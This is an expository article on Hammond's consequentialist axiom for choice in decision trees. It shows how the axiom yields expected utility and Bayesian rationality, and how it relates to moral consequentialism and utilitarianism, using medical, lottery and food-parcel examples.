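# Hammond's Consequentialist Axiom in Dynamic Choice and Its Relation to Moral Consequentialism

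## Decision trees, expected utility and two meanings of "consequentialism"

Hammond's consequentialist axiom is a condition on rational choice in problems that unfold over time. It belongs to decision theory, the study of what an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires. Its best-known statement is in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, by the economist Peter Hammond (1988). Roughly, if two problems make the same prospects available, the agent must settle on the same prospects in both, whatever the order of decisions and chance events. Hammond proved that an agent who meets this condition and two others must rank risky prospects in a way that satisfies all but one of the requirements of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk.

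Moral philosophers use "consequentialism" for a theory of right action, and many economists use it for the practice of ignoring the past when deciding what to do next. Hammond's axiom is not quite either of these, though he had reasons for borrowing the word.

### A small tree

A patient with a painful illness can take tablets, which are certain to bring partial relief, or have an operation, which has an 80% chance of full recovery and a 20% chance of lasting damage. A decision tree is a diagram of such a problem. This one starts at a choice node, where the patient picks a branch. One branch leads to an end point, partial relief. The other leads to a chance node, where chance determines the branch with known probabilities, and from there to two more end points, full recovery and lasting damage.

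Each end point has a consequence. Before drawing any tree, Hammond fixes the consequence domain, the set of things that may count as consequences, and treats anything outside it as irrelevant to the choice. A lottery is a set of consequences with a probability attached to each. The operation is a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of recovery and a 20 per cent chance of damage. The tablets also count as a lottery, with all the probability on one consequence.

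Now suppose she has a scan before choosing a treatment. Half the people with her symptoms turn out to have something that heals by itself, so their branch of the tree ends in good health. The other half are ill and face the choice between tablets and an operation. The original tree is now part of a larger one. The part of a tree that starts at a given node is called that node's subtree. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, compares it to a gardener's cutting, because the part cut off just before the node is itself a complete tree.

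A strategy specifies a choice at every choice node that the agent might reach. If the scan finds the illness, the patient can take the tablets or have the operation, so there are two strategies. Each strategy produces one lottery over the whole tree. The tablet strategy gives a 50 per cent chance of good health and a 50 per cent chance of partial relief. The operation strategy gives a 50 per cent chance of good health, 40 per cent of full recovery and 10 per cent of lasting damage. These two lotteries make up the feasible set, which contains every lottery that some strategy in the tree can produce.

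In a larger tree, one finds the feasible set by working backwards from the end points. At a choice node, the set contains every lottery available along any branch, since the agent can have any of them. At a chance node, it contains every mixture formed by taking one lottery from each branch and weighting them by the branches' probabilities. The patient's choice node offers two lotteries, and the chance node for the scan mixes each half and half with good health.

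### The four conditions behind expected utility

Decision trees show which lotteries an agent can get, and expected utility theory concerns how the agent ranks them. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose ranking meets four conditions ranks lotteries as if by calculating their expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states these conditions in the form that most philosophers now use.

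- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. A patient who finds the tablets neither better than the operation, nor worse, nor exactly as good, breaks it.
- Transitivity: the ranking never runs in a circle. Someone who prefers tablets to surgery, surgery to physiotherapy and physiotherapy to tablets breaks it.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which of them the agent prefers. If the patient prefers the operation to the tablets once she knows that she is ill, she must also prefer the operation strategy before the scan, because both strategies contain the same half chance of good health.
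- Continuity: if one lottery is worst, one best and one in between, some mixture of the worst and the best is exactly as good as the one in between. A patient who compares treatments by their chance of full recovery, and looks at the chance of partial relief only to break ties, breaks it. For her the faintest chance of recovery beats relief for certain, so no mixture of recovery and damage ever comes out level with relief.

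A ranking that satisfies completeness and transitivity is an ordering. Critics have attacked all four conditions. Against completeness, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is doubtful whether anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Continuity can look absurd because it implies that people would accept some risk of death for ten dollars, but they do take such a risk when they cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

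Independence has been disputed the longest, and Hammond's work is largely a contribution to that dispute. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that many people make inconsistently with it. In one version, someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. You can have $2,400 whatever the ticket, or a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the certain $2,400. If the $2,400 that both options pay on those 66 tickets is removed, the choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, and many of the same people now choose the $2,500. Independence forbids this reversal, because the only thing that changed was a part common to both options. Their reasoning isn't foolish, since in the first choice the gamble adds a 1 in 100 chance of getting nothing when they could have had a sure gain, whereas in the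 second they will probably win nothing anyway.

When a ranking satisfies all four conditions, we can assign each consequence a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its consequences' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The utilities come from the agent's own preferences. Suppose the patient would be indifferent between the tablets and an operation that succeeded three times in four. If lasting damage has utility 0 and full recovery has utility 1, partial relief must have utility 0.75. The operation actually on offer succeeds four times in five, so its expected utility is 0.8, and she should have it. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, like those of a thermometer, so a scale from 1 to 5 gives the same verdict, with relief at 4 and the operation at 4.2.

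So utility in this sense represents a ranking of lotteries and need not measure welfare. The same utilities could represent the preferences of two patients even if the consequences range from torment to bliss for one and from poor to slightly less poor for the other. The four conditions also do not require anyone to want sensible things, and both a saint and a miser can satisfy them. Thoma points out in *Decision Theory* that expected utility theory rules out certain combinations of preferences but does not restrict the content of a person's ends.

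### Three uses of one word

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* (2003) defines consequentialism in the broad sense as the view that normative properties depend only on consequences. The best-known form concerns right action. Vallentyne (2006), in *Consequentialism*, states the strict version, on which an act is permissible if and only if its consequences are morally at least as good as those of every alternative open to the agent. Consequences here include everything that will happen if the agent performs the act, however remote. The theory needs a standard of goodness, and utilitarianism uses total wellbeing. If one act gives three people 40, 30 and 20 units of wellbeing, a second gives them 30, 20 and 40, and a third gives them 0, 10 and 20, a utilitarian may do either of the first two, which tie at 90, but not the third. Other consequentialists rank outcomes by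 equality or desert, for example. From here on, "moral consequentialism" means this theory of right action.

Hammond traces the word "consequentialism" to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who used it in 1958 for a doctrine she wanted to attack.

Hammond's axiom contains no standard of goodness. It requires only that two decision trees with the same feasible set lead to the same chosen lotteries. Suppose the hospital now asks the patient to sign a form before the scan, fixing her treatment in case she turns out to be ill. She chooses before learning the result, so the tree has a different shape, but her feasible set is still the same two lotteries with the same probabilities. If she would sign for the operation, she must also choose it in the original tree, where she decides after the scan. A person who cares only about money can satisfy this condition, and so can someone who wants to do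 as much harm as possible, as long as the timing of their choices doesn't affect the result.

In Mongin (2019), *Interview of Peter J. Hammond*, Hammond explains why he called the axiom consequentialism. He says it expresses the economist Kenneth Arrow's claim that one should judge an act by its consequences, and that it fits the statistician Leonard Savage's definition of an act as nothing more than an assignment of consequences to states of the world. He recalls that the main idea came to him in 1974 or 1975, for trees without chance nodes, that he saw in 1980 that it would yield independence once chance nodes were added, and that he found the label only a few years later. The echo of moral philosophy was still deliberate. Hammond (2011), *Consequentialist social norms for public decisions*, begins with Thomas Aquinas's denial that a consequence can make a good action evil and John Stuart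 Mill's claim that the morality of actions depends on their consequences. The axiom shares Mill's idea that only consequences should explain a choice, but leaves out his further idea that one should choose the best of them.

Economists who write about choice over time often mean something else by "consequentialism". Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, describes it as the decision maker's ignoring the history in the decision tree. Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, define it as the requirement that a choice at a node be independent of risks forgone in the past. For example, the patient who has just had a bad scan had an even chance of good health an hour ago. On the economists' principle, she should ignore that lost chance and choose as she would if she had walked in with the diagnosis already made.

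This comes close to two of Hammond's conditions taken together. The first, consistency in subtrees, requires that what is acceptable at a node be the same whether the subtree is seen as part of a larger tree or as a fresh problem, so what happened earlier doesn't matter. The second, the consequentialist axiom, applies to the fresh problem and requires that only its feasible set matter, not the shape of its tree. Together they imply that the agent at any node considers only the lotteries still within reach. In the interview, Hammond states the axiom in this combined form, for every choice node of every tree, and adds that it should hold in each subtree as much as in the whole.

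The economists' condition is close to Hammond's but not the same, because someone can disregard the past and still care about the order of future events. For example, a patient might prefer to hear all her news on one day rather than wait through two rounds of it. She looks only forward at each node, so she meets the economists' condition, but she also cares about the shape of the tree, so she can violate Hammond's. Sarin and Wakker need a separate condition, invariance, to exclude her. In their framework, invariance, consequentialism and dynamic consistency together imply independence. Dynamic consistency means that the choices an agent makes along the way agree with the strategy she would have picked at the start.

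Hammond's use of "dynamic consistency" and "consequentialism" is nearly the reverse of Sarin and Wakker's. In the interview, he gives the name "dynamic consistency" to his condition on subtrees, which is almost exactly what Sarin and Wakker call consequentialism. He therefore describes the economist Mark Machina, who defends agents with preferences like those in Allais's example, as denying dynamic consistency. In Sarin and Wakker's terms, Machina's agents keep dynamic consistency and give up consequentialism. Both descriptions refer to the same position, and Machina's objection to "consequentialism" has nothing to do with whether the end justifies the means.

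### Constraints and promises

Moral consequentialism has a well-known difficulty with forbidden means. As Vallentyne puts the case, it permits an agent to torture and kill one innocent person when that is the only way to stop others from doing the same to two, all else being equal. Most people find this abhorrent. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished between goals and side-constraints. If avoiding killing is a goal, an agent should commit one killing to prevent two. If "do not kill" is a side-constraint, it limits what she may do, even to prevent more acts of the same kind. An agent under a side-constraint considers whether she would do the killing herself, as well as how many people are dead at the end of each branch.

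Commitments raise a related problem. Suppose that before the scan, the patient's daughter, who is terrified of surgery, makes her mother promise to take the tablets if the news is bad. The news is bad, and the patient still thinks surgery gives her the better health prospects. She has the same treatment options as another patient who made no promise. Should she choose as that patient does? If only what lies ahead can count, the promise seems irrelevant. Hammond replies that if a past resolution matters ethically, then keeping or breaking it is one of the consequences, and one should redraw the end points to show it. There is a long argument over whether this reply saves the axiom or makes it empty.

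Distinguishing the three uses leaves three questions open. Hammond applied his axiom to ethical decisions as well as self-interested ones, so does a moral code that satisfies it have to be a form of moral consequentialism? Do the patient who keeps her word and the agent who will not kill one person to save two really break the axiom, or do they only seem to because their decision trees leave something out? If they do break it, do they lose anything they themselves would care about by doing so?

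## How Hammond derives expected utility from choices in trees

Hammond's derivation grew out of the problem of people making plans and later abandoning them. In 1956 the economist Robert Strotz showed that someone who plans their spending over many years will usually want to change the plan later, even if nothing unexpected has happened, unless they discount the future at a constant rate. Hammond read Strotz's paper as a young researcher at Oxford, and in 1976 he published a paper on changing tastes.

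Suppose a man is curious about a drug. He would most like to try it once and stop, his second choice is never to try it, and his last is to become addicted. But after one dose he will want to carry on. If he ignores this, he takes the first dose intending to stop and becomes an addict. If he could have fixed the whole course in advance, he would have chosen a single dose. The same three outcomes are available in both cases, but he gets his favourite in one and his least favourite in the other.

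Economists often avoid such problems by treating a consumer as someone who makes one lifelong plan. Hammond told Mongin that his work on changing tastes showed when this simplification is valid. It is valid in every finite tree only if the agent's preferences are transitive and stay the same along the way. In his 1977 paper, *Dynamic Restrictions on Metastatic Choice*, he used this result to argue for transitivity. He wanted a new argument because he doubted the money pump, the story in which an agent with circular preferences accepts a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own ranking. The story usually leaves out that the agent gets poorer with each trade and may not be willing to pay as much for the next one.

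The 1977 argument did not involve risk. In 1980, while travelling from a congress in Aix-en-Provence to a conference in Caen, Hammond realized that chance nodes would yield independence. He was due to speak in Caen about a problem for egalitarians, which is that an efficient allocation that starts out equal rarely ends up equal when people disagree about probabilities. He rewrote the talk, published it in 1983, and set out the full theory in 1988.

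### Behaviour norms and the three axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern start with an agent who already ranks lotteries, whereas Hammond starts with behaviour and tries to prove that a ranking must lie behind it. A behaviour norm β assigns to each choice node n of every tree T a set β(T, n) of one or more branches that the agent may acceptably take. If the agent can abstain, abstaining is one of the branches at that node.

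We find the feasible set F(T) by working backwards through the tree, as before. We find the choice set Φ(T) the same way, except that at each choice node we keep only the branches that the norm allows. For the patient whose scan has an even chance of finding an illness, F(T) contains two lotteries, one for each treatment she could have if she is ill. If her norm allows only the operation when she is ill, Φ(T) contains only the lottery that results from choosing the operation. If it allows both treatments, Φ(T) equals F(T).

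One of Hammond's three conditions on the norm, unrestricted domain, requires it to cover every finite tree that can be built from the consequence domain. Hammond argues that a theory with a narrower scope would have no answer to some problems that might arise, and that a complete theory should handle even purely hypothetical ones. His proofs need the condition because they use trees that the agent may never face. He later told Mongin that a smaller domain would do, as long as it included the trees in the proofs.

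Consistency in subtrees concerns the relation between a tree and its parts. If T(n) is the subtree that starts at node n, the condition is

β(T, n′) = β(T(n), n′) for every choice node n′ in T(n).

Hammond calls this almost tautological. When the agent reaches n, the problem left to solve is T(n), so it will do whatever the norm prescribes for T(n). If the norm prescribed something different for n as part of the larger tree, that prescription no longer has any force. We might as well define β(T, n) as β(T(n), n), which makes the norm consistent automatically. The exception is a resolution that matters ethically, like the patient's promise to her daughter. The argument won't convince anyone who believes in resolute choice, which means carrying out an earlier plan because it was the plan.

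The consequentialist axiom is that if F(T) = F(T′), then Φ(T) = Φ(T′). Equivalently, there is a single choice function C, which picks out the acceptable lotteries from any finite set of lotteries, such that

Φ(T) = C(F(T)) for every tree T.

Hammond told Mongin that the derivation depends on this axiom far more than on the others. Part of it is hard to dispute, since two identical trees represent the same problem. The substantive step is to treat trees of different shapes as the same problem whenever they make the same lotteries available. He compares this to von Neumann's treatment of games, in which each player privately gives an umpire a complete strategy and the umpire carries it out. He thinks this simplification is wrong for most games but right for problems with one decision maker. The axiom is a claim about how people should choose, and it is often false of how they do choose, since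 an umpire would make a great difference to the man with the drug.

The man with the drug does satisfy consistency in subtrees, because after the first dose he does exactly what he would do if his problem had started there. Hammond notes in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* that even a naive agent who ignores his own changing tastes meets this condition, but breaks the consequentialist axiom except in very special cases. So consistency rules out very little until we combine it with the consequentialist axiom.

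### Why the choices must follow a ranking

An agent that meets the three axioms behaves as if it ranked all lotteries and chose the best one available. To prove this, we define x R y ("x is at least as good as y") to mean that x is acceptable when x and y are the only options, or x ∈ C({x, y}). Since the norm always accepts something, x R y or y R x (or both), so R is complete. If the agent accepts both options, the theory counts them as equally good, although someone who couldn't compare them and picked one at random would behave the same way.

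Transitivity is harder to derive. The argument compares two trees. In the flat tree, the agent chooses once from x, y and z. In the staged tree, it can either take z now or continue to a later node, where it chooses between x and y. Both trees have the feasible set {x, y, z}, so by the consequentialist axiom they have the same choice set, C({x, y, z}). By consistency in subtrees, the agent treats the later node as a new choice between x and y, so it accepts whatever is in C({x, y}) there.

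This gives us two facts:

- If x is acceptable out of all three, then x R y. The only way to get x in the staged tree is through the later node, where the agent accepts x only if x ∈ C({x, y}).
- If x is acceptable out of all three and y R x, then y is acceptable out of all three. If the agent can acceptably end up with x, it can acceptably go on to the later node, and once it is there it can acceptably take y.

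The letters are interchangeable, because we can build a staged tree with any of the three lotteries as the early option.

Suppose that x R y and y R z. At least one of the three lotteries must be acceptable when all three are available. If z is acceptable, so is y, because y R z. If y is acceptable, so is x, because x R y. So x must be acceptable. It is then also acceptable when z is the only alternative, so x R z.

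The same argument works for larger menus if the agent can either take one of the other lotteries now or go on to choose between x and y. It shows that C(F) contains exactly the lotteries in F that are at least as good as every other lottery in F.

A circular ranking fails. Suppose that a patient prefers tablets to surgery, surgery to physiotherapy and physiotherapy to tablets, and that she accepts tablets when all three are available. In a tree where she can have surgery now or choose later between physiotherapy and tablets, she would choose physiotherapy at the later node, so she can't end up with tablets. Similar trees rule out surgery and physiotherapy. She would have to reject every treatment, but the norm requires her to accept at least one.

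Some moral philosophers think that ethics is too subtle to reduce to maximizing a ranking. Hammond replies that a ranking can have a simple structure even if the things it ranks are very complicated. Chess, for example, has an optimal strategy, which specifies a move for every position, but the game is too complicated for anyone to find it.

### Independence from a chance node

Now suppose that chance moves first. With probability a, the agent reaches a choice node and chooses between lotteries p and q. With probability 1 − a, it gets lottery r and has nothing to choose. It has two strategies, so the feasible set is

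{ap + (1−a)r, aq + (1−a)r}.

A flat tree in which the agent simply chooses between these two mixtures has the same feasible set.

In the tree where chance moves first, consistency in subtrees implies that the agent treats the choice between p and q as a fresh problem. It therefore accepts p if and only if p R q. To get the choice set for the whole tree, we mix whatever it accepts with r, so ap + (1−a)r is in the choice set if and only if p R q. By the consequentialist axiom, the flat tree has the same choice set. We therefore have

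p R q if and only if ap + (1−a)r R aq + (1−a)r,

which is the independence axiom.

The ticket version of Allais's example illustrates this. Let p be $2,400 for certain, let q be a 33/34 chance of $2,500 and a 1/34 chance of nothing, and let a be 0.34. If r is $2,400, mixing it with p gives $2,400 for certain, and mixing it with q gives a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. If r is nothing, the mixtures are a 34 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 33 per cent chance of $2,500. These are the example's two choices, and many people take the certain $2,400 in the first and the chance of $2,500 in the second.

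In the corresponding trees, someone first draws one of the 100 tickets. If it is one of a particular 34, the agent chooses between p and q. If it is one of the other 66, the agent gets $2,400 in one tree and nothing in the other. When the agent chooses, it already knows that the ticket is not one of the 66, and it has the same options in both trees.

People with Allais's preferences have to give up either consistency in subtrees or the consequentialist axiom here. If they take p in one tree and q in the other, they violate the first, since they choose differently in identical subtrees. If they choose the same thing in both, they violate the second, since in at least one tree they depart from what they would have chosen before the draw. Each response has defenders.

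The definition of the feasible set also brings an assumption into the proof. When we multiply 0.34 by 33/34 to get a 33 per cent chance, we assume that a risk resolved in two stages is the same as a risk resolved in one. An agent who cares about the difference would reject this assumption before we reached the axioms.

### Branches with no probability

The proof of independence requires a to be greater than zero. Suppose we allowed branches with zero probability, and an agent had a choice between p and q on such a branch but was otherwise certain to get r. Whatever the agent plans to do on that branch, the result is r. Under a version of the axiom in Mongin's interview, the agent can choose a strategy if and only if its consequences are acceptable, so planning to take p and planning to take q are both acceptable. By consistency, p and q must then both be acceptable when the agent faces only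 that choice. Since p and q could be any two lotteries, the agent would have to be indifferent between all lotteries, including bliss and torment.

The equation Φ(T) = C(F(T)) doesn't imply this result on its own, because a branch with zero weight drops out of both sides. The result comes from accepting every strategy whose consequences are acceptable, including strategies that differ only on branches with zero weight.

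Hammond avoids the problem by pruning every branch with zero probability before the analysis starts, so the domain of trees is only almost unrestricted. This matters little when there is a single agent, because what it would do in an impossible situation is irrelevant. It is a bigger problem in game theory, because to check whether a set of strategies is an equilibrium, we need to know how the other players would respond if someone deviated, and in equilibrium the probability of a deviation is zero. Hammond therefore extends the theory to infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. In this extended theory, an agent first compares lotteries by their ordinary expected utility and uses the infinitesimal parts only to break ties.

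### What continuity adds

The three axioms imply only that the agent has an ordering that satisfies independence. To show this, we can start with any such ordering and construct a norm from it. Under this norm, at each choice node, the agent accepts every branch that still leads to one of the best feasible lotteries. Hammond cites his 1988 proof that this norm meets all three axioms.

So an agent can satisfy the axioms without maximizing expected utility if its ordering satisfies independence but no utility function can represent it. For example, a patient's treatment may end in full recovery, partial relief or lasting damage. She ranks treatments lexicographically, always choosing the one with the lowest chance of damage and breaking ties by choosing the one with the highest chance of recovery.

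Her ranking satisfies independence. Suppose one treatment has a 1 per cent chance of damage, another has a 2 per cent chance, and we mix each half and half with a third treatment that has a 10 per cent chance. The mixtures have a 5.5 per cent and a 6 per cent chance of damage, so she still prefers the one with the first treatment. If the first two treatments have the same chance of damage, so do the mixtures, and the same reasoning then applies to the chance of recovery.

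No single scale of numerical utilities can represent this ranking. Suppose damage has utility 0 and recovery has utility 1. The patient prefers certain relief to a 99 per cent chance of recovery and a 1 per cent chance of damage, so the utility of relief must be more than 0.99. She also prefers it to any higher chance of recovery that leaves some chance of damage, so its utility must be more than every number below 1. But she prefers certain recovery to certain relief, so the utility of relief must also be below 1, and no number meets both conditions. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, represents a ranking like hers with two utility scales. On the first, recovery and relief both get 1 and damage gets 0. On the second, recovery gets 1 and the other two get 0. The patient compares treatments on the second scale only if they tie on the first.

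To exclude rankings like this, Hammond adds a continuity axiom. It applies to a sequence of trees that differ only in the probabilities at their chance nodes, where these probabilities converge to positive limits. If the agent accepts a particular branch in every tree from some point in the sequence onwards, it must also accept that branch in the tree with the limiting probabilities.

The cautious patient breaks this condition. Suppose she can choose between two operations. The first has a 10 per cent chance of damage and a 90 per cent chance of relief. The second leads to either damage or recovery, and its chance of damage is 10.1 per cent in the first tree, 10.01 per cent in the next, 10.001 per cent in the one after that, and so on. She chooses the first operation in every tree because its chance of damage is lower. In the limit, both operations have a 10 per cent chance of damage, but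 the second has a 90 per cent chance of recovery, so she accepts only the second. Continuity would require her to accept the first as well.

Hammond calls continuity a minor condition, but it has a large effect on ethics because it excludes any view that gives one consideration absolute priority over another. He acknowledges in the 2022 paper that lexicographic preferences seem relevant to philosophical arguments about how to weigh people's competing claims.

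Once we have continuity, we can construct a utility function. The mathematicians Israel Herstein and John Milnor gave a standard proof in 1953. Suppose that a less cautious patient is choosing between certain relief and an operation that leads to either recovery or damage. We gradually increase the operation's chance of recovery from 0 to 1. At the low end, she prefers relief, and at the high end, she prefers the operation. By completeness, relief or the operation is at least as good as the other at every point in between. By continuity, the range of chances where relief is at least as good includes its own end point, and so does the range where the operation is at least as good. The two ranges must therefore meet somewhere, and at that chance of recovery she is indifferent. (For the cautious patient, relief is better at every chance below 1 and worse at 1 itself, so the ranges never meet.)

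That chance is the utility of relief, 0.75 for the patient in the earlier example. By independence, we can replace relief with this operation in any lottery without changing how good the lottery is. In a lottery with a 50 per cent chance of relief, a 40 per cent chance of recovery and a 10 per cent chance of damage, the replacement makes the chance of recovery 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.4 = 0.775 and the chance of damage 0.225. We can reduce every lottery to a single chance of recovery like this, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility. By independence, she also prefers a higher chance of recovery to a lower one, so she prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

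### Unknown probabilities

So far, every branch at a chance node has had a known probability, as on a roulette wheel. Many uncertain events are more like a horse race, where the probabilities aren't given. Hammond's 1988 theory covers these as well by adding event nodes, where the state of the world determines the branch and the tree doesn't assign probabilities to the states. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which it rains tomorrow. A strategy now results in a lottery for each possible state, and we can work backwards to find the feasible set as before.

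The argument for independence also works when an event node replaces the first chance node. Suppose the agent will choose between λ and μ if event E happens, and will get ν if it doesn't. In the flat version, the agent chooses in advance between "λ if E, otherwise ν" and "μ if E, otherwise ν". The two trees have the same feasible set, so the agent must prefer the first combination if and only if it prefers λ to μ given E. This is a version of Savage's sure-thing principle.

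It rules out a pattern of choices that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are either black or yellow, in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball than a black one, but they would also rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. In each case they prefer the bet with known odds.

Now suppose they first find out whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, they choose to bet on red or black. In one tree, a yellow ball wins nothing, which corresponds to the first pair of bets. In the other, a yellow ball wins the prize, which corresponds to the second pair. The choice between red and black is the same in both trees, so an agent that meets the axioms must make it in the same way, and can't prefer red in the first pair and black in the second. This argument doesn't assume that the agent assigns a probability to each colour.

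With continuity, we can represent the agent's preferences by assigning a number to each consequence in each state. The agent maximizes the sum of these numbers over the states, averaging within any state where the consequence depends on known probabilities. But we can't separate probability from utility in these numbers. Suppose that staying dry in the rain scores 6 points more than getting wet. The probability of rain could be 0.3 and the utility difference 20, or the probability could be 0.6 and the difference 10.

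To separate them, Hammond assumes state independence, meaning that the agent ranks lotteries over consequences the same way in every state. The 2022 paper uses a more general version, in which different states can have different possible consequences, as with a potentially fatal accident. The ranking in each state only has to be part of a single ranking that covers all the consequences. In each state, the agent must also strictly rank at least three consequences from best to worst.

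Under these conditions, the number for consequence y in state s must equal α(s) + ρ(s)u(y). Here u is a utility function that is the same in every state, α(s) is a constant that doesn't affect any choice, and ρ(s) is a positive weight that measures how much the state counts. The probability of a state is its weight divided by the total weight of all the states. If rain has a weight of 1, cloud 3 and sun 4, their probabilities are 1/8, 3/8 and 1/2. If the agent learns that it won't be sunny, only the weights 1 and 3 are left, so the probability of rain becomes 1/4. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new information, gives the same result, since 1/8 divided by 1/2 is 1/4.

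### Avoiding predictable regret

Hammond's 2022 paper gives the theory a new motivation, in response to the economist Itzhak Gilboa. Gilboa suggested that a person's behaviour is irrational if they would want to change it after seeing an analysis of it. This makes rationality depend on what each person would regret, so someone who understands the independence axiom and is happy to violate it would not be irrational. Hammond agrees that regret is the right test, but applies it to the consequences of behaviour instead of to the axioms.

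Hammond takes his example from Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to have a radio installed, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trivial. But if he already had the car, he certainly wouldn't spend $93.85 on a radio for it, so buying it with the car would be a mistake. Savage told this story to explain why he had come to see it as an error that his own choices in Allais's example violated independence.

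Such consequences are predictably regrettable, because the man could have seen the mistake in advance. Bad luck after a good decision doesn't make consequences predictably regrettable, and neither does the feeling of regret, which Hammond would treat as one of the consequences. He also leaves aside outcomes that the agent couldn't predict because its decision tree was too simple to include them.

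A regret function R picks out the regrettable lotteries in each feasible set F, possibly none but never all of them. The remaining lotteries are acceptable, so C(F) is F without R(F), and a regret function carries the same information as a choice function. The agent also has a preference between each pair of lotteries, given each event. Hammond calls this family of preferences prerational if some regret function agrees with it about every pair, and some rule of behaviour for all finite trees leads, at every node, to exactly the feasible lotteries that are not regrettable under that function.

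His Theorem 6.3 shows that a family of preferences is prerational if and only if each ranking is complete, transitive and satisfies independence, and the family satisfies the sure-thing principle. The proof adapts the 1988 arguments about staged trees and trees in which chance moves first. Theorem 7.16 shows that, given state independence and enough variety in the consequences, preferences are prerational and continuous if and only if they are Bayesian rational with no zero probabilities. As Hammond explains in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, an agent is Bayesian rational if it attaches subjective probabilities to uncertain events, maximizes expected utility and revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

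The sure-thing principle rules out zero probabilities because it holds in both directions. If an agent prefers λ to μ given rain, it must also prefer "λ if it rains, otherwise ν" to "μ if it rains, otherwise ν". An agent that gave rain a probability of zero would be indifferent between the two. So a prerational agent can't treat any state in its own model as impossible, just as trees with known probabilities can't contain impossible branches.

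The 2022 version also no longer needs consistency in subtrees as an axiom. The agent makes a plan at the start of the tree and may make a new one at every later node. Hammond defines its actual behaviour at a node as the first step of the plan it has on arrival. He accepts that plans are typically inconsistent, but actual behaviour is always consistent under this definition. The man with the drug plans to stop after one dose and later plans to continue. His actual behaviour is to continue, and Hammond assesses the result of continuing. If the man ranks addiction below the other two outcomes, he ends up with a consequence he could have predicted he would regret.

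Hammond regards the 2022 paper as an advance on the 1988 one. It relies on fewer axioms, but its definition of a plan still contains the assumption behind consistency, because each new plan depends only on the subtree the agent faces. If two people face the same subtree and one has already resolved to do something, that resolution can't make a difference under the theory unless it changes the consequences. Anyone who rejected the 1988 axiom for this reason has the same reason to reject the new definition.

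## What must be added to reach utilitarian ethics

Hammond's axioms constrain how an agent's choices in different trees fit together, but not what the agent is trying to bring about. Suppose a woman is expecting a food parcel for herself and her neighbour. She can keep it and leave him the scraps, which gives her 10 units of wellbeing and him 2. She can share it, which gives her 6 and him 8. Or she can throw it away, which gives both 0. Her utility is her own wellbeing if she is an egoist, minus her neighbour's wellbeing if she is a sadist, and the total if she is a utilitarian.

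| | Keep | Share | Throw away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Sadist | −2 | −8 | 0 |
| Utilitarian | 12 | 14 | 0 |

A coin toss determines whether the parcel arrives. If it gets lost, the result is the same as if she had thrown it away. In one tree, she decides after the parcel arrives. The egoist keeps it, the sadist throws it away and the utilitarian shares it. In another tree, she leaves instructions before the toss. Deciding before the toss halves every number in the table, because half the time everyone ends up with 0, so each agent makes the same choice as before. All three maximize expected utility, so they satisfy the axioms in every other finite tree.

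### Hammond's word and the philosophers' word

Mongin asked Hammond how his consequentialism relates to that of moral philosophers. Hammond answered with the history of his theorem and its links to Arrow and Savage, but didn't compare the axiom with any moral theory.

As the parcel example shows, we can restate any moral code that satisfies Hammond's axioms as an instruction to bring about the best available lottery, but "best" might mean best for the agent or worst for the neighbour. The code is a form of moral consequentialism only if it ranks consequences by how morally good they are.

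Hammond's category is also wider because it allows the ranking of outcomes to depend on who is evaluating them, whereas standard versions of moral consequentialism rank outcomes the same way whoever is acting. Hammond suggests that the world might be better if we all held ourselves to higher standards than we hold others to.

### Three premises about society

To get from the axioms to a utilitarian objective, Hammond adds premises about how consequences affect different people. He first gives the consequence domain more structure. A personal consequence combines a person's own characteristics, such as tastes, talents and needs, with the state of society as it applies to them. A social consequence is a profile that lists one personal consequence for each person. The domain contains every such profile, including impossible ones in which Ann lives under one tax system and her neighbour Bob under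 another.

If an ethical norm for this domain satisfies the axioms and continuity, it maximizes the expected value of some social welfare function w. So far, w could be almost anything, including the welfare of whoever is worst off. But the profiles already exclude values that don't belong to anyone. Someone who thinks it would be bad if an ancient forest burned down after the last person had died can only record this as a loss to somebody. Hammond accepts this restriction because he thinks only what matters to individuals should matter ethically.

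The second premise, individualistic consequentialism, is that only each person's own lottery over personal consequences matters, and not how the lotteries are correlated. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use an example with fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and neither likes coconuts. In one prospect, a fair coin decides whether they both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In the other, the coin decides which of them gets the fruit they like and which gets a coconut. Both prospects give Ann an even chance of an apple and Bob an even chance of a strawberry, so Hammond's premise implies that the prospects are equally good. An egalitarian would disagree, because the second prospect always leaves one of them worse off than the other.

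The premise excludes concern about correlations only when they make no difference to any individual's prospects. Some parents of young children, for example, take separate flights so that they can't both die in the same crash. Each parent has the same chance of dying either way, but the child is much less likely to lose both. The premise doesn't apply here because the child's prospects are different.

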